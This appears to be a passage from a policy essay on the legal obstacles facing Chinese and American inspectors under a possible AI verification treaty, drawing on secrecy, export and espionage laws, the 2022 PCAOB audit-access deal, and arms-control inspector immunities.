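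The Chinese inspector's worst legal problem would be getting into a room of machines that the Pentagon rents. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 allows people access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a secrecy agreement, and they need the information for their work. A Chinese official could not realistically meet the first condition. The rules for weapons technology are also strict about what a visitor sees. Berkeley Lab's guide *Above EAR99* equates visual access with export under those rules. Managed access could let the site keep the room closed, but the inspector would then need another way to check that it held no undeclared run.

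Other laws protect commercial secrets. Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The act would apply to the American official who escorted the inspector, but not to the inspector. The Economic Espionage Act, under which prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, carries up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. It could apply to the inspector unless a treaty granted immunity.

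In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Under the Constitution, the government may therefore owe the owner compensation if it promises to keep a secret and then discloses it or lets a competitor use it. A treaty that forced a developer to open its training logs could lead to a very large compensation claim.

### The return visit to China

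The American inspector in China would face broader and less specific laws. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy, and state bodies need approval before they give such secrets to foreigners. The revision added "work secrets", meaning information that state bodies produce or obtain in their work that is not a state secret but would do some harm if it leaked, and left the detailed rules to later measures. An official at a state-owned data centre could reasonably be unsure whether an electricity contract or a customer list was a work secret, and the safe choice would be to refuse to show it.

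China's Data Security Law (2021) forbids companies and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and the authorities can close the business. A treaty inspectorate isn't obviously a law enforcement body, but a company facing those penalties would probably ask for approval anyway. Separate rules require a security review before anyone sends "important data" abroad. These could apply to an inspector's copies even if the approval requirement did not.

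Under China's revised Counter-Espionage Law (2023), spying covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. The law does not define those interests precisely, so the authorities could treat an American inspector who photographed a power meter in a Chinese data centre as a spy. The employee who let the inspector in would run a similar risk.

China has its own version of the deemed-export rule. Its Export Control Law (2020) covers controlled technology that Chinese citizens or organisations provide to foreigners, even if the technology never crosses a border. In August 2020 the government added several kinds of AI, including systems that recommend content based on users' data, to its separate list of restricted technologies. The US government was then pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. A Chinese company would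 need permission to explain a listed system in detail to the inspector.

American regulations often specify items numerically, down to a chip's processing score, while Chinese laws leave more of the decision to officials. This makes it harder to predict from the text what a Chinese company would have to withhold, but it also means the Chinese government could allow an inspection without changing much of the law.

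### The auditors' files

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies with shares traded in the United States. Firms in mainland China and Hong Kong audited well over a hundred of these companies, but for more than a decade the Chinese government would not let the PCAOB examine the firms' working papers freely, citing national sovereignty and state secrets. A revised Chinese Securities Law, in force from March 2020, also barred anyone from giving foreigners documents about securities business without approval.

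Weeks later Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two years. Chinese companies worth about $1 trillion were at risk of delisting.

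The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. In the PCAOB's account, its terms were:

1. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
2. Its inspectors would see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, and could keep the information they needed.
3. They could interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

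Some material, such as personal data, was for viewing only. The Chinese securities regulator described the agreement differently, emphasising that the files would pass through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Each government could therefore present the agreement at home as a success.

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, from the mainland, and PwC in Hong Kong, examining four audits by each. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. Later that year it fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, mostly because staff at two PwC firms had shared answers to training tests. China also dropped an older rule that required Chinese regulators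 to lead such inspections on its territory.

This is good evidence that secrecy laws can quickly stop being an obstacle. China's data and secrets laws stayed in force throughout, but officials approved the access. The access also appears to have been genuine, since inspectors faulted seven audits in eight, which would have been unlikely if they had seen only what their hosts selected. The penalty helped because it was large and automatic, so American officials could not easily trade it for a concession on something else.

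The auditors' case is a weaker precedent for inspecting the most sensitive material. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, China Life and three other large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York exchange. They may have left partly for financial reasons, but leaving also put their auditors' files beyond the reach of future inspections. The PCAOB did inspect audits of some state-owned companies that remained. A government could similarly respond to an AI agreement by moving its most secret projects to sites that the agreement did not cover.

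Viewing-only access would also do little to protect a training method, because an inspector could memorise it. Only the Chinese side was under pressure, because its companies wanted American investors' money. Two equal Provers would need another reason to admit inspectors.

American officials have also managed to check goods inside China. The Commerce Department can visit foreign buyers to see whether exported equipment is where it should be, but it needs the host government's cooperation. In October 2022 it announced that it might add companies to its main trade blacklist if their government prevented these checks. The Chinese authorities then allowed a series of visits, and by December the department had removed about 25 Chinese companies from its list of unverified buyers. These visits are more like counting chips than reading a training log, and they again followed a threat of lost trade.

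### How the law has made room for inspectors

Treaties have dealt with similar barriers by giving inspectors special legal status. The Chemical Weapons Convention grants them many of the protections of diplomats while they carry out their duties. The host can't arrest them, and their papers, samples and approved equipment are inviolable. The IAEA's inspectors have comparable protections under its agreements with states. Without such terms, an American inspector in China would depend on how the security services interpreted the Counter-Espionage Law.

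Immunity would also protect a dishonest inspector's notebook. Under an AI agreement, the two governments could limit immunity to records in an agreed format and leave everything else at the site under a joint seal, much as the Americans and Soviets agreed to store their X-ray images at Votkinsk.

License Exception GOV, part of US export law (eCFR), lets suppliers send many controlled items to the IAEA and Euratom for safeguards work without applying for a licence each time, and it also covers chemical weapons inspections. These exceptions mainly apply to inspectors' equipment. An AI version would also have to cover what inspectors see, what they discuss and the results they send home. American inspectors would need a similar exception to take advanced chips into China for re-running samples. They would also need Chinese permission to bring the chips in and, harder to get, permission to take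 them out after they had processed Chinese data.

The American export rules would be the easiest barrier to remove. The Commerce Department filed its November rule on the 16th and put it into effect three days later, before asking for public comment. It can also relax controls, as it did in January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licences for certain chips bound for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also spoken for Washington on the AI talks with Beijing, so some of the people who would negotiate an exception already help set the controls. But the regulations don't show whether these officials would want an exception, and their policy towards China both loosened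 and tightened in 2026.

China's government could approve disclosures under its own secrecy laws, but companies and employees would need that approval in writing before they could safely cooperate. A data-centre manager could not tell from a general promise of openness by Xi whether a customer list was a work secret. The agreement could attach a list of the records, rooms and staff that inspectors might ask to see, and each government could clear everything on it in advance.

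Inspectors would wait longest to enter private American property, because Congress would probably have to pass a law providing for warrants, confidentiality and compensation. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, with the extra limits on inspectors it had insisted on. At that pace, if an agreement were signed at the Miami summit this month, inspectors could not enter an unwilling company's data centre until autumn 2032.
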